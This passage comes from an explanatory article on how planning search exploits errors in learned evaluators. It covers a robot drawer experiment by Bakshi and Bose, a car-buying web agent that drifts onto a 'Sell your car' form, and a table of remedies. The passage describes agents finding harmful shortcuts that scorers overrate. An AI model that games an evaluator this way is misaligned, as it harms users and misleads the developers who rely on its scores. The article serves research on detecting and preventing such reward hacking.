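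These tests used the simulator's true return as the judge, which a deployed robot wouldn't have, so Bakshi and Bose repeated the drawer test with people as judges. When the person who had labelled the scorer's training data also judged the 100 pairs, the rule relied too heavily on the scorer, because a judge who shares the scorer's bias tends to agree with its mistakes. The drawer opened in only five of ten runs. When a second person judged the pairs, the robot barely searched and opened the drawer every time.

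Ties made this worse by making the scorer look more accurate than it was. Both people called about 70% of the pairs too close to decide, which left only the easy ones. Correcting for the share of ties restored the first person's result to ten out of ten.

The rule also protects poorly against rare harm. Suppose one proposal in 100 is harmful and always gets the top score, but the scorer orders every other pair correctly. The 100 pairs would contain about two harmful proposals, so the measured agreement would be about 98%. The estimated error spread would be only 6% of the score spread, and the rule would allow a very hard search, which would often find the harmful proposal. To catch such errors, a developer would have to add many harmful proposals to the test and count those mistakes separately.

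### Labelling where the search goes

The remedies so far leave the evaluator unchanged. Bakshi and Bose also improved it, by using half of a budget of 500 labels on the situations that search produces. They trained the evaluator on 250 pairs from the original data, let the robot plan with it, and labelled 250 new pairs from the resulting episodes. With the retrained evaluator, hard search achieved a return of 834 on the drawer task, compared with 504 when all 500 labels came from the original data. The drawer opened in eight of ten runs, compared with 11 of 20.

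Combining the new labels with the cautious ensemble raised the return to 975 and opened the drawer in all ten runs. This is about as good as using 2,000 labels from the original data, and better than the policy alone, which had a return of 898. Bakshi and Bose conclude that, of the remedies they tried, labelling the planner's own episodes helped most, although they tested it on only one task and with synthetic labels.

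For the car buyer's agent that ended up on the "Sell your car" form, this would mean labelling actions on that form instead of additional ordinary purchases. One round may not be enough, since the retrained evaluator can lead the search to other pages.

Collecting these labels on a live account can cause the harm they are meant to prevent. Developers can instead collect the episodes on a test copy of the site, or have people label proposed actions the agent never executes. The labels must also record harm, or they will only confirm the high scores given to harmful shortcuts.

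### Which errors each remedy addresses

| Remedy | Error it addresses | Error it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Soft selection | A few overrated candidates at the top of the ranking | Mistakes that many candidates share |
| Tuning β or *N* on true values | Scores that mislead mainly at the top | Overrated actions too rare to appear in the sample |
| Pessimistic selection | Overrated actions that the policy seldom proposes | Overrated actions that the policy proposes often |
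| Several evaluators | Mistakes on which the evaluators disagree | Mistakes learned from the same labels, or due to facts missing from the page |
| PRM uncertainty estimates | Noisy labels and some unfamiliar situations | Harmful actions that reliably pass the success check |
| Reweighting safety and progress | One score being less reliable than the other | Reliability that varies from task to task |
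| Calibrated search limit | Poor ranking of the search's own proposals | Bias shared with the judge, and rare harmful proposals |
| Labels from the search's own episodes | Missing training data for situations that search reaches | Harm that the labels don't record |
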